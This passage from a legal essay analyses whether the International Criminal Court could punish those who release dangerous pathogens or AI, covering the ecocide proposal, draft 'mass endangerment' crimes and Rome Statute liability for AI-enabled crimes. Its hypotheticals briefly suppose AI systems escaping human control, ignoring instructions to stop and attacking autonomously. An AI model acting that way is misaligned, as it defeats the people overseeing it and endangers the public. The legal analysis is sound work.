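Some of the results conflict. Jo and Simmons found stronger effects on governments than on rebels, whereas Jacqueline McAllister found that the Court might deter rebels in African civil wars but not governments. Jo and Simmons also write that M23, a Congolese rebel group, apparently behaved better after the Court convicted Thomas Lubanga in 2012. But Broache studied M23 and its predecessor and found that the conviction coincided with more atrocities and child recruitment, and that violence declined only when Bosco Ntaganda surrendered the following year.

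Using statistical models, Dancy found less atrocity-level violence over time in countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts. Dancy concludes that courts generally prevent violence by expressing norms and deter it only in some situations. That would support McKinnon's hopes for postericide, but the causation could partly run the other way. International courts can most easily arrest and convict people who have already lost power, and by then the violence may have ended for other reasons.

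None of this research concerns scientists, AI companies or people trying to destroy the world, so it supports only cautious predictions about them. Someone who wants everyone dead, including themselves, has no reason to fear prison or disgrace. Company leaders should be easier to deter than rebels, because they have careers, investors and reputations to protect and usually live at known addresses. But the likelihood of punishment seems to matter more than its severity, and a leader in a country that has not joined the Court might reasonably think that likelihood is close to zero.

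Early intervention would depend mostly on national authorities, since the Court has no police and its investigations take years. Jo and Simmons found that states that joined the Court were more likely to strengthen their own laws on international crimes. If governments did the same after ratifying a crime of omnicide or postericide, their police could arrest a group while it was still growing a pathogen, or raid a laboratory before one escaped.

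## The proposal to add ecocide, 2021 to 2026

The proposal for ecocide has advanced further than those for postericide or omnicide. Three governments have formally submitted it to the Assembly of States Parties with a complete definition. Ecocide concerns damage to the environment, so it would cover few disasters involving pathogens or AI. But it would let the Court punish people for knowingly creating a danger in peacetime, as a crime of reckless release would also have to do.

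### The definition

The Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, convened a panel of twelve lawyers, who published a definition of ecocide in June 2021. They defined it as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" that the acts will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Vanuatu later submitted this definition with draft Elements of Crimes and a commentary, and all three appear in a 2024 report of the ICC Assembly of States Parties.

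"Acts" include omissions, so a mining company's directors could commit the crime by never repairing a dam that holds back toxic waste. An act is unlawful if it breaks national or international law. The panel included national law because international law contains few outright bans on damaging the environment. The accused must know the facts that make the conduct illegal but need not know the law. The commentary suggests that states could excuse someone who took every reasonable care, for example by relying on an official approval that turned out to be invalid.

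A lawful act can still be wanton if the accused recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The panel adapted this test from the war crime of launching a disproportionate attack, in which the harm is weighed against military advantage. According to the commentary, the crime does not cover lawful and socially useful activities, such as building houses or producing food, if people carry them out responsibly and the alternatives would do more harm.

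Damage is severe if it involves very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life. It is widespread if it extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people. It is long-term if it is irreversible or if the environment cannot recover naturally within a reasonable time. The Rome Statute's environmental war crime requires damage to meet all three criteria, while the 1976 treaty on environmental modification requires only one. The panel chose a standard between these two, requiring damage to be severe and either widespread or long-term.

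### A crime of creating danger

Lentz's *State Support for Investigation, Prosecution, and Adjudication* points out that the prosecution would not have to prove that any damage occurred. Suppose the mining company's directors keep filling the reservoir after their engineers warn that the dam will probably collapse into a major river. They could be guilty even if inspectors drain the reservoir in time. The prosecution would still have to prove that a disaster was substantially likely and that the directors knew it.

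The panel set the mental element below the near-certainty that Article 30 requires, because people can seldom foresee environmental damage with that much confidence. The commentary compares the new standard to recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. As a precedent, it cites the war crimes of misusing flags and emblems, for which the accused need only know that the conduct "could result in death or serious injury". This precedent supports a lower mental element but not an endangerment offence, because those crimes require the misuse to have killed or seriously injured someone.

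The definition gives no probability for a "substantial likelihood". Less than 50 per cent might be enough, but the phrase suggests a higher probability than the "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in the American Model Penal Code. A defence lawyer could plausibly argue that a one-in-ten chance is a substantial risk but not a substantial likelihood, and judges must resolve ambiguities in the accused's favour.

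The draft also deals inconsistently with people who avoid finding out. According to the commentary, reckless disregard covers those who never consider whether the damage would outweigh the benefits, but the accused must still know that the damage is substantially likely. Directors who told their engineers to stop inspecting the dam might therefore escape conviction.

### From Vanuatu's request to the Working Group

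In December 2019 Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, asked the Assembly to consider making ecocide a crime. Two years later, Vanuatu, Samoa and Bangladesh hosted an event where campaigners presented the panel's definition to the Assembly's members, according to Stop Ecocide International's *20th session of the Assembly of States Parties*.

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the amendment on 9 September 2024. Vanuatu introduced it to the Working Group on Amendments that day and presented the draft Elements of Crimes on 6 November. The Working Group's report records no comments from other states on ecocide, so it gives little idea of how they reacted.

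African support began with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which announced its backing in October 2024. Nigeria followed in May 2025, and the Republic of the Congo and Burundi in July, according to *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for lawyers who practise at the Court. Burundi is no longer a member of the Court, so it cannot vote on the amendment. *‘Ecocide’ Named Top Priority at UN Africa Summit* reports that Africa's environment ministers also agreed in 2025 to set up a committee to study whether mass destruction of ecosystems should be a crime. The committee's findings will go to the ministers' next regular session.

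Jojo Mehta, who heads Stop Ecocide International, said in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* that the Working Group had concentrated on aggression in 2025. Mehta still thought the campaign had "progressed at rocket speed", and pointed to a vote that October at the World Conservation Congress on endorsing recognition of ecocide. Of the 46 states that voted, more supported it than abstained and only a handful objected, including Norway, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of those four, only Norway belongs to the Court. The abstentions may matter more than the objections, since in the Assembly they would count against the amendment.

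By early December 2026 members had not adopted the proposal, and they had more urgent problems. According to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), the United States had imposed sanctions on the Court itself on 9 October, and the organisers had cut the Assembly's relocated session from eleven days to eight. Vanuatu helped host an event at the session on environmental harm and reparations on 3 December, which the ICC's Trust Fund for Victims advertised. A week earlier, *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) had warned that members seemed to be preparing to change the treaty to satisfy President Trump. They did not change it at the session, but governments trying to keep the Court's jurisdiction from shrinking may have little time for a new crime.

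### Vague terms and the weighing of benefits

The ICC Forum, an online debate series, asked legal scholars in May 2026 whether states should adopt the proposal. In *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, Killean cautiously supports a new crime but thinks the panel's definition leaves prosecutors and judges too much to work out. The panel chose a general formula because a list of forbidden acts would miss unforeseen harms. Killean suggests combining a general definition with examples and an open-ended category for new kinds of harm. Some such guidance seems necessary. A pond, for instance, can be an ecosystem, so destroying one might count as "widespread" damage, and only the separate severity requirement would keep the case out of an international court.

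Rosemary Mwanza replies that the law is already clearer than critics think. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate, even when many countries contribute to it. Conduct bad enough to be ecocide would almost always involve harm that states must already prevent. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that such damage is wrong under international law, but a weaker answer to the complaint about vagueness, because a government's duty to regulate polluters does not establish which of a company director's decisions are criminal.

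Critics have also objected to weighing environmental damage against social and economic benefits, because this implies that enough profit or growth could justify destroying a forest. Killean would replace the "clearly excessive" test with a less demanding one, such as whether the risk was unjustified, and suggests banning the worst harms, like the extinction of a species, whatever the benefits. The law of war already has a similar rule in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage regardless of the military advantage.

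Killean cites two practical defences of the panel's approach. Christina Voigt, a panel member, thought states would be less likely to adopt a definition that considered only nature. Darryl Robinson argued that a crime with no balancing test would ignore how people depend on the environment and would criminalise too much. Robinson's argument seems right for farming and transport, which damage the environment but feed and move billions of people. But it does not rule out a few absolute bans on damage that no one needs to cause.

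Hamilton (2025) argues in *Criminalizing Ecocide* that the balancing test wrongly treats people as separate from nature. A dam may give people a reservoir but also destroy fisheries they depend on, so in Hamilton's view judges should weigh harm to nature and people together against the benefits. The objection is partly overstated, because the panel's definition of severe damage includes grave effects on human life and on natural, cultural and economic resources. But the balancing test does not require judges to count every harm to people that the damage causes.

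### Who would face trial

Hamilton thinks the only certain benefit of an international crime is the message it sends, and warns that prosecutors could use the panel's definition against people who are already marginalised. Because the definition includes the word "unlawful", a government could outlaw a poor community's traditional use of a forest and then describe the community's leaders as environmental criminals. The International Criminal Court's gravity requirement would probably stop such a case there, but national courts applying a copy of the definition might have no equivalent requirement.

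The opposite worry is that powerful offenders would escape, since Article 25 lets the Court try only human beings. Killean points out that boards and committees share the decisions that destroy ecosystems, which makes it hard to prove any one person's guilt. A trial may even help a company by letting it blame a few executives and keep the profits. Others think the threat of prison deters executives more than the threat of a fine deters companies. Both arguments can be true, and punishing both companies and individuals would address them, but for now only national law can punish companies.

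Lentz worries instead that the Court can hardly manage its present work. The number of people member states had failed to arrest or hand over rose from 12 in December 2021 to 33 in December 2025. Governments that ignore warrants for war crimes may be even less willing to arrest someone for a crime as unfamiliar as ecocide. Lentz would therefore add the crime only if members also promised more support. The strain has since grown, and nine of the eighteen judges were under American sanctions by November 2026, according to Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*.

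Weiss and colleagues agree that the Court is not well equipped to take on ecocide and would need environmental scientists and forensic ecologists, but still support the amendment. These views are reasonably consistent, because ratification takes so long that the Court would probably have years to prepare. Its condition in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its condition in the mid-2030s.

They also overstate the legal effect of adding ecocide to the Rome Statute. They argue that it would oblige every member to make ecocide a national crime and would automatically create universal jurisdiction, which allows a country to try foreigners for crimes committed abroad. The treaty does not expressly do either. It encourages members to pass their own laws, because a state that cannot prosecute a crime may have to leave the case to the Court, but each government decides the extent of its own courts'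 jurisdiction.

### The Prosecutor's policy on environmental damage

The Prosecutor's Office of the International Criminal Court launched its *Policy on Addressing Environmental Damage through the Rome Statute* on 4 December 2025, after two rounds of consultation. The policy does not depend on any amendment to the Statute. It explains how people can commit the four existing crimes by damaging the environment, or cause environmental damage while committing them. For example, a militia that poisoned wells to drive villagers off their land could be guilty of a crime against humanity. The Office promised to treat such cases as a strategic priority and to help national authorities with their own cases.

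Severe environmental harm can be prosecuted as an international crime only when it is part of genocide, a crime against humanity, a war crime or aggression. That was already true before the policy, although Sarliève and Martini (2026) write in *From Policy to Practice* that such harm "can now be prosecuted as an international crime". Jojo Mehta welcomed the policy but described reckless harm in peacetime as the most obvious thing it cannot cover. The policy would not make the managers in the reckless release case any easier to prosecute, because an accident would still not count as an attack on civilians.

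The policy might still lead to cases that prosecutors would otherwise have neglected, but past experience gives limited reason for optimism. Hamilton notes that the Prosecutor's Office had already promised in 2016 to give particular consideration to crimes that involve destroying the environment. Nine years later, it had not charged anyone with an environmental crime, according to Weiss and colleagues, who thought it could have considered charges over the destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam in June 2023.

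### European and national laws

European governments have moved faster than the Court's members by agreeing on rules for their own courts. The European Union adopted a directive on environmental crime in April 2024 and gave its members until 21 May 2026 to write it into national law. The European Commission's draft left out ecocide, but the European Parliament wanted it included. As a compromise, the directive requires heavier penalties for the most serious offences, and its introductory text says these can include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'". The directive also requires countries to make companies liable, whereas the Rome Statute covers only individuals.

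The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on environmental crime for signature on 3 December 2025. The convention also avoids creating a crime called ecocide, according to The Brussels Times. Its most serious offence requires an intentional act that causes substantial, far-reaching and irreversible damage to air, soil, water, a protected habitat or an ecosystem. This offence is narrower than the panel's definition, because damage must occur and knowing of a risk may not be enough.

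Some countries use the word "ecocide" in their own laws. Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026 as part of a new penal code, and two weeks later Croatia's government approved a bill and sent it to parliament, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. France has an ecocide offence in its climate legislation, and Ukraine has begun to apply its own ecocide law to damage from the Russian invasion. Politicians have introduced bills in Brazil, the Netherlands, Argentina, Italy, Scotland and Peru, among other places. The Environmental Law Institute counts fourteen states and the European Union as having adopted the crime. Counting the European Union is generous, because its directive only compares some offences to ecocide.

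These laws help the campaign at the Court in two ways. Governments that have already defined ecocide in national law have less reason to worry about the burden of changing their laws, as some delegations did during the talks on aggression. Trials in national courts could also show how judges interpret words such as "severe". But national laws may also reduce the pressure for an amendment, and the European texts suggest that governments agree more easily when they avoid the word "ecocide".

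Campaigners could instead try to add environmental destruction to a planned UN convention on crimes against humanity. Rohini Mehta explains in *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026) that the convention copies the wording of Article 7, so it would still require an attack on civilians, which the proposed crime of ecocide does not.

### What would carry over to pathogens and AI

The ecocide definition might already cover a few biological disasters. Mirror bacteria that infected wild animals and crops across a continent would damage the environment, and a company that released them recklessly could be guilty. A pathogen that infected only people is a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that humans are part of the biosphere, which the definition includes in the environment, and that "severe" damage includes grave effects on human life. Judges would probably rule that those effects count only when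 they result from damage to the environment. Deaths caused by an AI system that disabled hospitals and power stations would fit the definition even less well.

States would therefore need a separate crime, but its drafters could borrow much of the panel's work.

| Feature of the ecocide definition | Engineered pathogens | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on civilians or policy required | Carries over | Carries over |
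| No actual harm required | Carries over | Carries over |
| Liability for omissions | Carries over if the law says who must act | Carries over if the law says who must act |
| "Substantial likelihood" | Too high for some serious risks | Too high, and harder to estimate |
| Breach of national law | Useful where biosafety rules exist | Useful only where binding safety rules exist |
| Weighing harm against benefits | Workable for most laboratories | Easy for the accused to exploit |
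| Severe and widespread or long-term damage | Replace with a number of deaths | Replace with a number of deaths |

The simplest adaptation changes only the harm. The following text is an illustration and not a real proposal:

> "Mass endangerment" means unlawful or wanton acts or omissions by a person who knows that the acts or omissions are substantially likely to kill at least 100,000 people. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for a loss of life that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits.

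In the reckless release case, the managers know that the containment is failing, but 100,000 people will die only if the pathogen escapes and then causes a pandemic. If the chance of escape is 50 per cent and the chance that an escape causes a pandemic is 20 per cent, the chance of mass death is 10 per cent, which may not be a substantial likelihood. The managers could also say that the safety reports included only the chance of escape. The definition might therefore not cover them, even though it seemed likely to.

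The simple version also fails when the release is deliberate. An attacker who wants to kill millions but expects the pathogen to die out does not know of a substantial likelihood that it will succeed. Under this text, that attacker could have a better defence than a company that looks negligent but whose scientists understood the risk. A group could still be charged with murder and extermination under Article 7, but a lone attacker could not, because the article requires an organisation.

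Weighing lives against benefits is hardest for AI. Suppose a company's leaders release a system that they think has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, which makes the expected number of deaths 800 million. About 60 million people die each year, and the leaders may sincerely believe that the system, if it works, will prevent half of those deaths by curing diseases. On their figures, the lives saved would exceed the expected deaths after about 27 years (800 ÷ 30). The draft Elements of ecocide refer to "foreseeable" benefits, which might let judges dismiss such hopes as speculation. But the prosecution would have to show that the danger was *clearly* excessive, and the judges would have to decide how many lives it is acceptable to risk for a cure for cancer.

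A second illustrative version tries to fix these faults:

> "Mass endangerment" means releasing or operating a biological agent or AI system, or failing to contain one for which the person is responsible, either (a) with intent to kill at least 100,000 people; or (b) unlawfully or wantonly, knowing that it is capable of killing that many and that there is a substantial risk of losing control of it. "Wantonly" means with reckless disregard for a danger that the expected public benefits do not justify. Neither private profit nor the likelihood that someone else would have created the same danger counts as a public benefit. No benefit justifies a substantial risk of human extinction.

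The biotechnology managers would now probably be guilty. They knew from the reports that they were losing control of the pathogen, and people who work with it can hardly deny knowing what it can do. They may also have broken biosafety rules, in which case the judges would not have to weigh any benefits. The crime would be complete once the managers knowingly carried on with failing containment, so the police could arrest them before anything escaped. Vaccine researchers who followed the rules and kept the risk of a leak very low would not be guilty.

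The AI version of the case is even harder to prove. The testers warned that the system might escape human control, but a system that escapes may not be able to kill 100,000 people, and the firm could call experts to testify that this one could not. Biologists can often judge how dangerous a pathogen is from its relatives and from animal studies, whereas a new AI system may have no close precedent. If the country where the firm works has no binding rules on releasing dangerous systems, the prosecution would also have to show that the release was wanton.

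In the dangerous development case, the leaders would probably still be innocent, because they have not released the system and building it might not count as "operating" it. Drafters could add the word "developing", and the last sentence of the definition would then stop the leaders from relying on the benefits they expect. But the prosecution would also have to prove that the unfinished system was capable of mass killing. The leaders' own estimate of a one in ten chance would be useful evidence that they knew of a danger, but it would not prove that the danger existed.

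Defining the crime by what leaders believed about a system, rather than by what the system could do, would solve that problem, but it would also cover people who wrongly believed a harmless system was dangerous. A company could also avoid prosecution by hiring only leaders who believed its systems were safe. A narrower crime might forbid building particular kinds of system without a licence, whatever the builders believed. This rule would be less flexible than the ecocide definition, but engineers could check whether it applied before they started work.

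## Who could be charged for crimes committed with AI

The Rome Statute has no offence of endangering people with AI, so prosecutors can charge those who build, sell or use AI only with taking part in one of the four existing crimes. This works fairly well when someone deliberately uses AI to hurt people, but badly when the system does something nobody intended.

### The Prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

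In its policy of 3 December 2025 on crimes committed by digital means, the Prosecutor's Office promises to treat such cases "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" and to pursue those who facilitate the crimes as well as those who commit them (GMA Integrated News, *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*). The policy does not create new crimes or expand the Court's jurisdiction, so hacking and online fraud remain matters for national courts unless they form part of one of the Court's crimes or facilitate one. The Court has no publicly known case focused on cyber-enabled crimes (CADE, *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*).

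According to ASIL, the Office recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that prosecutors need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the Court, thought the March 2025 draft policy dealt inadequately with AI systems that are partly autonomous or hard to understand. The legal scholar Christine Carpenter complained of "the Absence of Mens Rea and AI Considerations" (*mens rea* is the mental element of a crime) in the title of a commentary listed in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Symposium on the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's Draft Policy* (2025). A month after the final version appeared, Chatham House still found it difficult to say who is responsible when an AI system behaves in ways its operators could not foresee.

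Three of the four crimes need little adaptation. An official could commit genocide by hacking a dam to flood a protected group's villages, and a hate campaign on social media could help prove the intent. Rebels who crash aircraft by disabling air traffic control could be guilty of a crime against humanity. A single cyber operation is enough if it is part of a wider attack on civilians. Cyber operations could also amount to aggression, though the Office expects that, for now, aggressors will combine them with physical force.

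War crimes are harder to charge because many of them require an "attack", which the law of armed conflict defines as an act of violence. The Office considers a cyber operation an attack at least when its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include injury, death or damage to civilian objects. Switching off the power to a hospital could therefore qualify. Governments disagree about operations that merely stop something from working. Denmark, Israel and Peru would require physical damage, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would count the disabling of a computer network. The Office takes no position on whether data alone can be a civilian "object". If an army used an AI system to erase a country's pension records and nobody was hurt, prosecutors could not be sure that judges would consider it a war crime.

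Faking evidence with AI may be easier to prosecute than any of these. The Court can punish people who tamper with its evidence or witnesses, and Just Security suggests that deepfake cases may be more straightforward than those about sophisticated attacks on infrastructure.

### Committing a crime with AI

Apart from defining crimes, the Rome Statute lists modes of liability, the ways of taking part in a crime that make a person responsible for it. Coco tests them on four invented people:

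- A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's autonomous weapon then strikes civilians, as the specialist intended.
- A general lets an autonomous weapon operate in a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. It destroys a school.
- A software engineer at an intelligence agency designs a social media algorithm to spread posts that incite violence against an ethnic minority. Riots and organised attacks follow.
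- An intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that picks people out by ethnicity and religion, despite recognising that others could misuse it. The government later uses the results to detain members of the group arbitrarily.

The specialist has probably committed the war crime of attacking civilians. Coco compares the weapon to the other side's gun, with the specialist pulling the trigger. The only doubt is whether corrupting data counts as an attack, and the Office's focus on effects suggests that it does.

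A general who ignores known errors in an AI weapon that then hits civilians may be guilty in one court but not in another. The UN tribunal for Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a court that followed it could convict the general. The International Criminal Court probably could not, because Article 30 of its statute requires the general to have been nearly certain that the weapon would hit civilians. It might convict if the weapon failed so often that the general fully expected this.

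Several people can also commit a crime together. In a variation on the general's case, a data analyst hides the weapon's errors, an engineer overrides its safeguards and the general authorises the strike. All three could be guilty if they shared a plan that they knew was virtually certain to result in the crime, and if each made a contribution without which the plan would have failed. A company head who approved the override for the same purpose could be tried with them.

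Some scholars would go further, using a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal called extended joint criminal enterprise. It holds people who join a criminal plan responsible for crimes outside the plan that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. The doctrine could apply to developers whose AI system did something worse than they had agreed on. Coco is unpersuaded, because a person must still commit the additional crime, and a machine cannot. The Rome Statute does not mention the doctrine, and the Court's judges have avoided it. It would also rarely apply to an ordinary AI company, which has no criminal plan for the system to exceed.

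### Acting through other people

Article 25 also covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is guilty. Lawyers have long applied this idea to a person who tricks an innocent one into doing harm. A few scholars would treat an AI system as the innocent party. Coco objects that the system is not a person and thinks it more accurate to say that its user commits the crime directly. The choice makes little difference, since the user is a perpetrator either way.

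The Court has convicted leaders for crimes their subordinates committed when the leaders controlled the organisation so thoroughly that subordinates complied almost automatically and anyone who refused could be replaced. Chatham House notes that strict training, payment and punishment can be evidence of such control, and that some cybercriminal groups may have it. An AI company would usually fit this description poorly, because its engineers can refuse an order and resign, but a firm in a dictatorship where refusal meant prison would fit it better.

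Someone who orders a crime must have authority over the person who receives the order, and the order can be as informal as a text message. Instigation requires no such authority. The engineer in the third scenario could be guilty of instigating persecution without meeting the rioters, provided that the algorithm influenced their decision to attack. If they had already decided to attack, the engineer did not instigate it. Prosecutors would look for internal messages and design choices that showed what the engineer intended.

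The ordinary case is a company whose algorithm promotes inflammatory posts because they hold people's attention. UN investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar. But neglecting the effects of a product differs considerably from urging people to kill. Coco notes that some tribunals have convicted instigators who knew only that a crime was substantially likely, but a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could not rely on those precedents because of Article 30.

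### Selling and maintaining the tools

The rules on assistance are probably the most important ones for AI companies, because their customers are more likely than their staff to commit atrocities. Armed forces increasingly depend on private firms for cloud storage and AI tools, and Just Security warns those firms to consider the risk of complicity.

Under one rule in Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who helps to commit a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A chief executive who sells a surveillance system purely for the money does not obviously have that purpose, even if the executive knows how the customer will use it. Many other courts require only knowledge. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced to death two men whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps. The prosecution had to prove that the men knew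 the gas was for killing people, but not that they wanted the killing to happen.

The second rule is closer to the Hamburg court's approach. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and the contributor only has to know that the group intends to commit the crime. The Court convicted Katanga under this rule for help that included arming the militia. Coco's example is a supplier who maintains an AI system for a client despite knowing that the client means to use it for crimes. Being indifferent to the victims would not give the supplier a defence.

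Coco thinks the intelligence officer in the fourth scenario might escape liability under the first rule, because the officer foresaw misuse but did not aim to bring it about. The second rule might still apply if officials had already decided to persecute the group and the officer knew it. Knowing only that a government might one day abuse the system would not be enough.

That distinction protects most sellers of general-purpose AI. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some of them are criminals without knowing what any particular group intends. That changes once someone informs the company. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute serious international crimes* (2025), the policy allows the Office to contact companies and employees directly and put them "on notice" of their alleged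 involvement. An executive who kept serving the customer after receiving such notice could hardly claim ignorance.

### Commanders and company heads as superiors

Superior responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to control their subordinates. Under Article 28, the prosecution must prove that the subordinates committed a crime, that the superior had effective control over them and the required awareness, and that the superior failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or have the offenders punished.

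Military commanders are responsible if they knew of the crimes or "should have known" of them in the circumstances. This is a negligence standard, far below the near-certainty that Article 30 requires. It also applies to anyone who effectively acts as a military commander, so the head of a private firm that flew armed drones for a government might be held to it. Other civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and only if the crimes concerned activities within their responsibility and control.

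The Rwanda tribunal applied the doctrine of superior responsibility to Ferdinand Nahimana, a manager of a radio station whose staff called for the killing of Tutsis. Chatham House thinks the heads of social media companies could be liable in the same way for crimes by their employees. They would not be liable as superiors for crimes by their users, because they do not employ users and cannot discipline them, but they might be liable for assisting those crimes.

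The "should have known" standard in Article 28 mostly does not apply to a general who trusts an unreliable weapon, because it concerns crimes by people under a commander's authority, and a weapon is not a person. Suppose that drone operators deliberately enter civilians' addresses into an AI targeting system, and their commander never looks at the logs that would have revealed it. The commander could be guilty. If the operators honestly trusted a faulty list of targets, they committed no crime, so the commander is not liable under Article 28, however careless the supervision was.

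If human subordinates misuse a system, the judges would have to decide how much technical understanding their commander should have. Coco leaves open whether they would require an expert's foresight or apply a more lenient standard. It seems reasonable to expect a commander to read test results and reports of earlier errors, but not to predict a kind of failure that the system's designers had never seen.

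The table sets out what each person would typically have to have done and known under the Rome Statute.

| | Developer | Company head | Military commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing | Deploys or sabotages a system, meaning to kill civilians or virtually certain that it will | Makes an essential contribution to a shared plan that is virtually certain to involve the crime, and knows it | Deliberately uses the system against civilians |
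| Acting through another person | Knowingly tricks an operator into launching an unlawful strike | Knowingly uses staff who obey almost automatically to carry out the crime | Knowingly uses troops who obey almost automatically to carry out the crime |
| Ordering or instigating | Designs a system to incite violence, knowing that it will influence people | Tells staff to commit the crime, or persuades a customer to | Orders troops to commit the crime |
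| Assisting | Builds a tool in order to help with a crime, or for a group that the developer knows intends one | Sells or keeps supplying a tool with the same purpose or knowledge | Lends equipment or intelligence with the same purpose or knowledge |
| Superior responsibility | Applies only to a developer who manages staff | Knew of employees' crimes, or consciously disregarded clear information about them, and failed to act | Knew or should have known of troops' crimes, and failed to act |

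### When the AI system does something nobody intended

Coco distinguishes crimes committed *with* AI from violations committed *by* AI. When a person uses the system as a tool to commit a crime, the modes of liability apply more or less normally. In a violation committed by AI, the system acts autonomously and unpredictably, and no human has the necessary state of mind. Some scholars call these violations "hard AI crimes", although they would not be crimes under the Rome Statute. Nobody could therefore be liable for assisting or instigating them, or as a superior, because those forms of liability require that someone else committed or, in some cases, attempted a crime.

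Even older software can have effects far beyond what was planned. The NotPetya malware, which seems to have been aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries. Chatham House also considers an AI system that starts an attack on its own, and asks whether this would count as an "attack" under the law of war crimes, since nobody launched it deliberately.

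The line between the two categories can move as people learn about a system, because an error that was a surprise at first becomes a known defect when it keeps happening. Repeated use also makes a mistake more likely. If a targeting system has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking civilians for fighters in each strike, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 strikes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. A commander who approves all 100 is virtually certain that some civilians will die by mistake. That still may not prove that the commander intended to attack civilians, because human soldiers also make mistakes and the law of war does not treat every foreseeable error as a crime. But the Katanga judgment gives some support for treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, and using a weapon that could barely distinguish civilians from fighters might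 count as an indiscriminate attack.

Even when somebody behaved badly, it may be hard to find out who. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. One team chooses the data, another trains the system, a third tests it, executives approve the release and a customer decides where to use it. Some of them may finish their work years before anything goes wrong. Suppose a tester knows the system sometimes ignores instructions to stop, while a sales manager knows the customer intends to connect it to weapons. Together they know enough to foresee a disaster, but the Court tries individuals and cannot add one person's knowledge to another's. Very large training datasets add to the difficulty because they can shape a system's behaviour in ways that no one person controls or understands.

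Companies leave digital records of who wrote, tested and approved what, so prosecutors would usually have more evidence of who was responsible than they do when they investigate a militia. Requiring a named person to approve each release would also establish who made that decision, though it would not prove that the person had a guilty state of mind.

### Why not charge the AI system

Most scholars reject punishing AI itself, although doing so would fill the gap left by hard AI crimes and a few argue that sufficiently autonomous systems may eventually warrant it. Coco argues that AI, as people usually understand it, has no intentions or awareness for a court to judge and cannot suffer punishment or feel guilt. Charging AI would also require a new kind of criminal law, and nobody has explained what a sentence would consist of.

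Many countries punish companies even though companies cannot feel guilt, so the argument about suffering is not decisive on its own. But a fine on a company takes money from its owners, who can then insist on better behaviour, and an AI system has no comparable owners. If the system is dangerous, a regulator could order the developer to shut it down without a trial. Convicting the system might also help the people responsible for it by giving the public something else to blame. Government experts discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them.

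### Why the Court cannot charge companies

At the Rome conference, France proposed that the Court should be able to try companies. During the negotiations, France narrowed the proposal to exclude states, other public bodies and non-profit organisations. The Court could have convicted a company only if it had also convicted someone who controlled the company and had committed the crime on its behalf and with its explicit consent.

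Many countries had no criminal liability for companies at the time. Some delegates worried that these countries could never use complementarity to keep a case against a company away from the Court, because they could not prosecute the company themselves. France could not get consensus and withdrew the proposal before a vote.

Supporters have since tried to revive the idea of prosecuting companies. The legal scholar Joanna Kyriakakis argued in 2008 that the objection about complementarity was weaker than it looked. African governments agreed in 2014 to give a planned regional criminal court jurisdiction over companies, but too few have ratified the agreement for it to take effect. The UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon had no express rule allowing it to try companies, but its appeals judges decided in 2014 that it could try them for contempt, and in 2016 it fined a newspaper's publisher €6,000.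 Contempt is much less serious than crimes against humanity, but the case shows that an international court can try a company.

The French text would not have solved the problem of many hands, because prosecutors would still have had to convict an individual before convicting the company. A rule based on the company's own failings, such as ignoring repeated warnings, would work better for AI. Either version would require an amendment to Article 25, and 110 states would currently have to ratify it.

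Until then, prosecutors can charge executives. The Office's policy commits it to investigating crimes committed in the course of business just as it would any others. A trial could send a chief executive to prison, reveal in detail what the company knew, and would probably frighten other executives. But the Court could not fine the company, change how it tests its systems or make it compensate the victims, since judges can order reparations only against the person they convict.

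The Office has some influence over companies without a trial. It may write to a company to encourage it to investigate itself or to stop working with a suspect. It can also warn a company that money or equipment it holds may come from crime, so that the company cannot later claim to have received them in good faith. These letters may affect more companies than prosecutions do, because a firm's lawyers and investors will probably take a letter seriously even if a conviction is unlikely.

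### Proposals to change aggression and incitement

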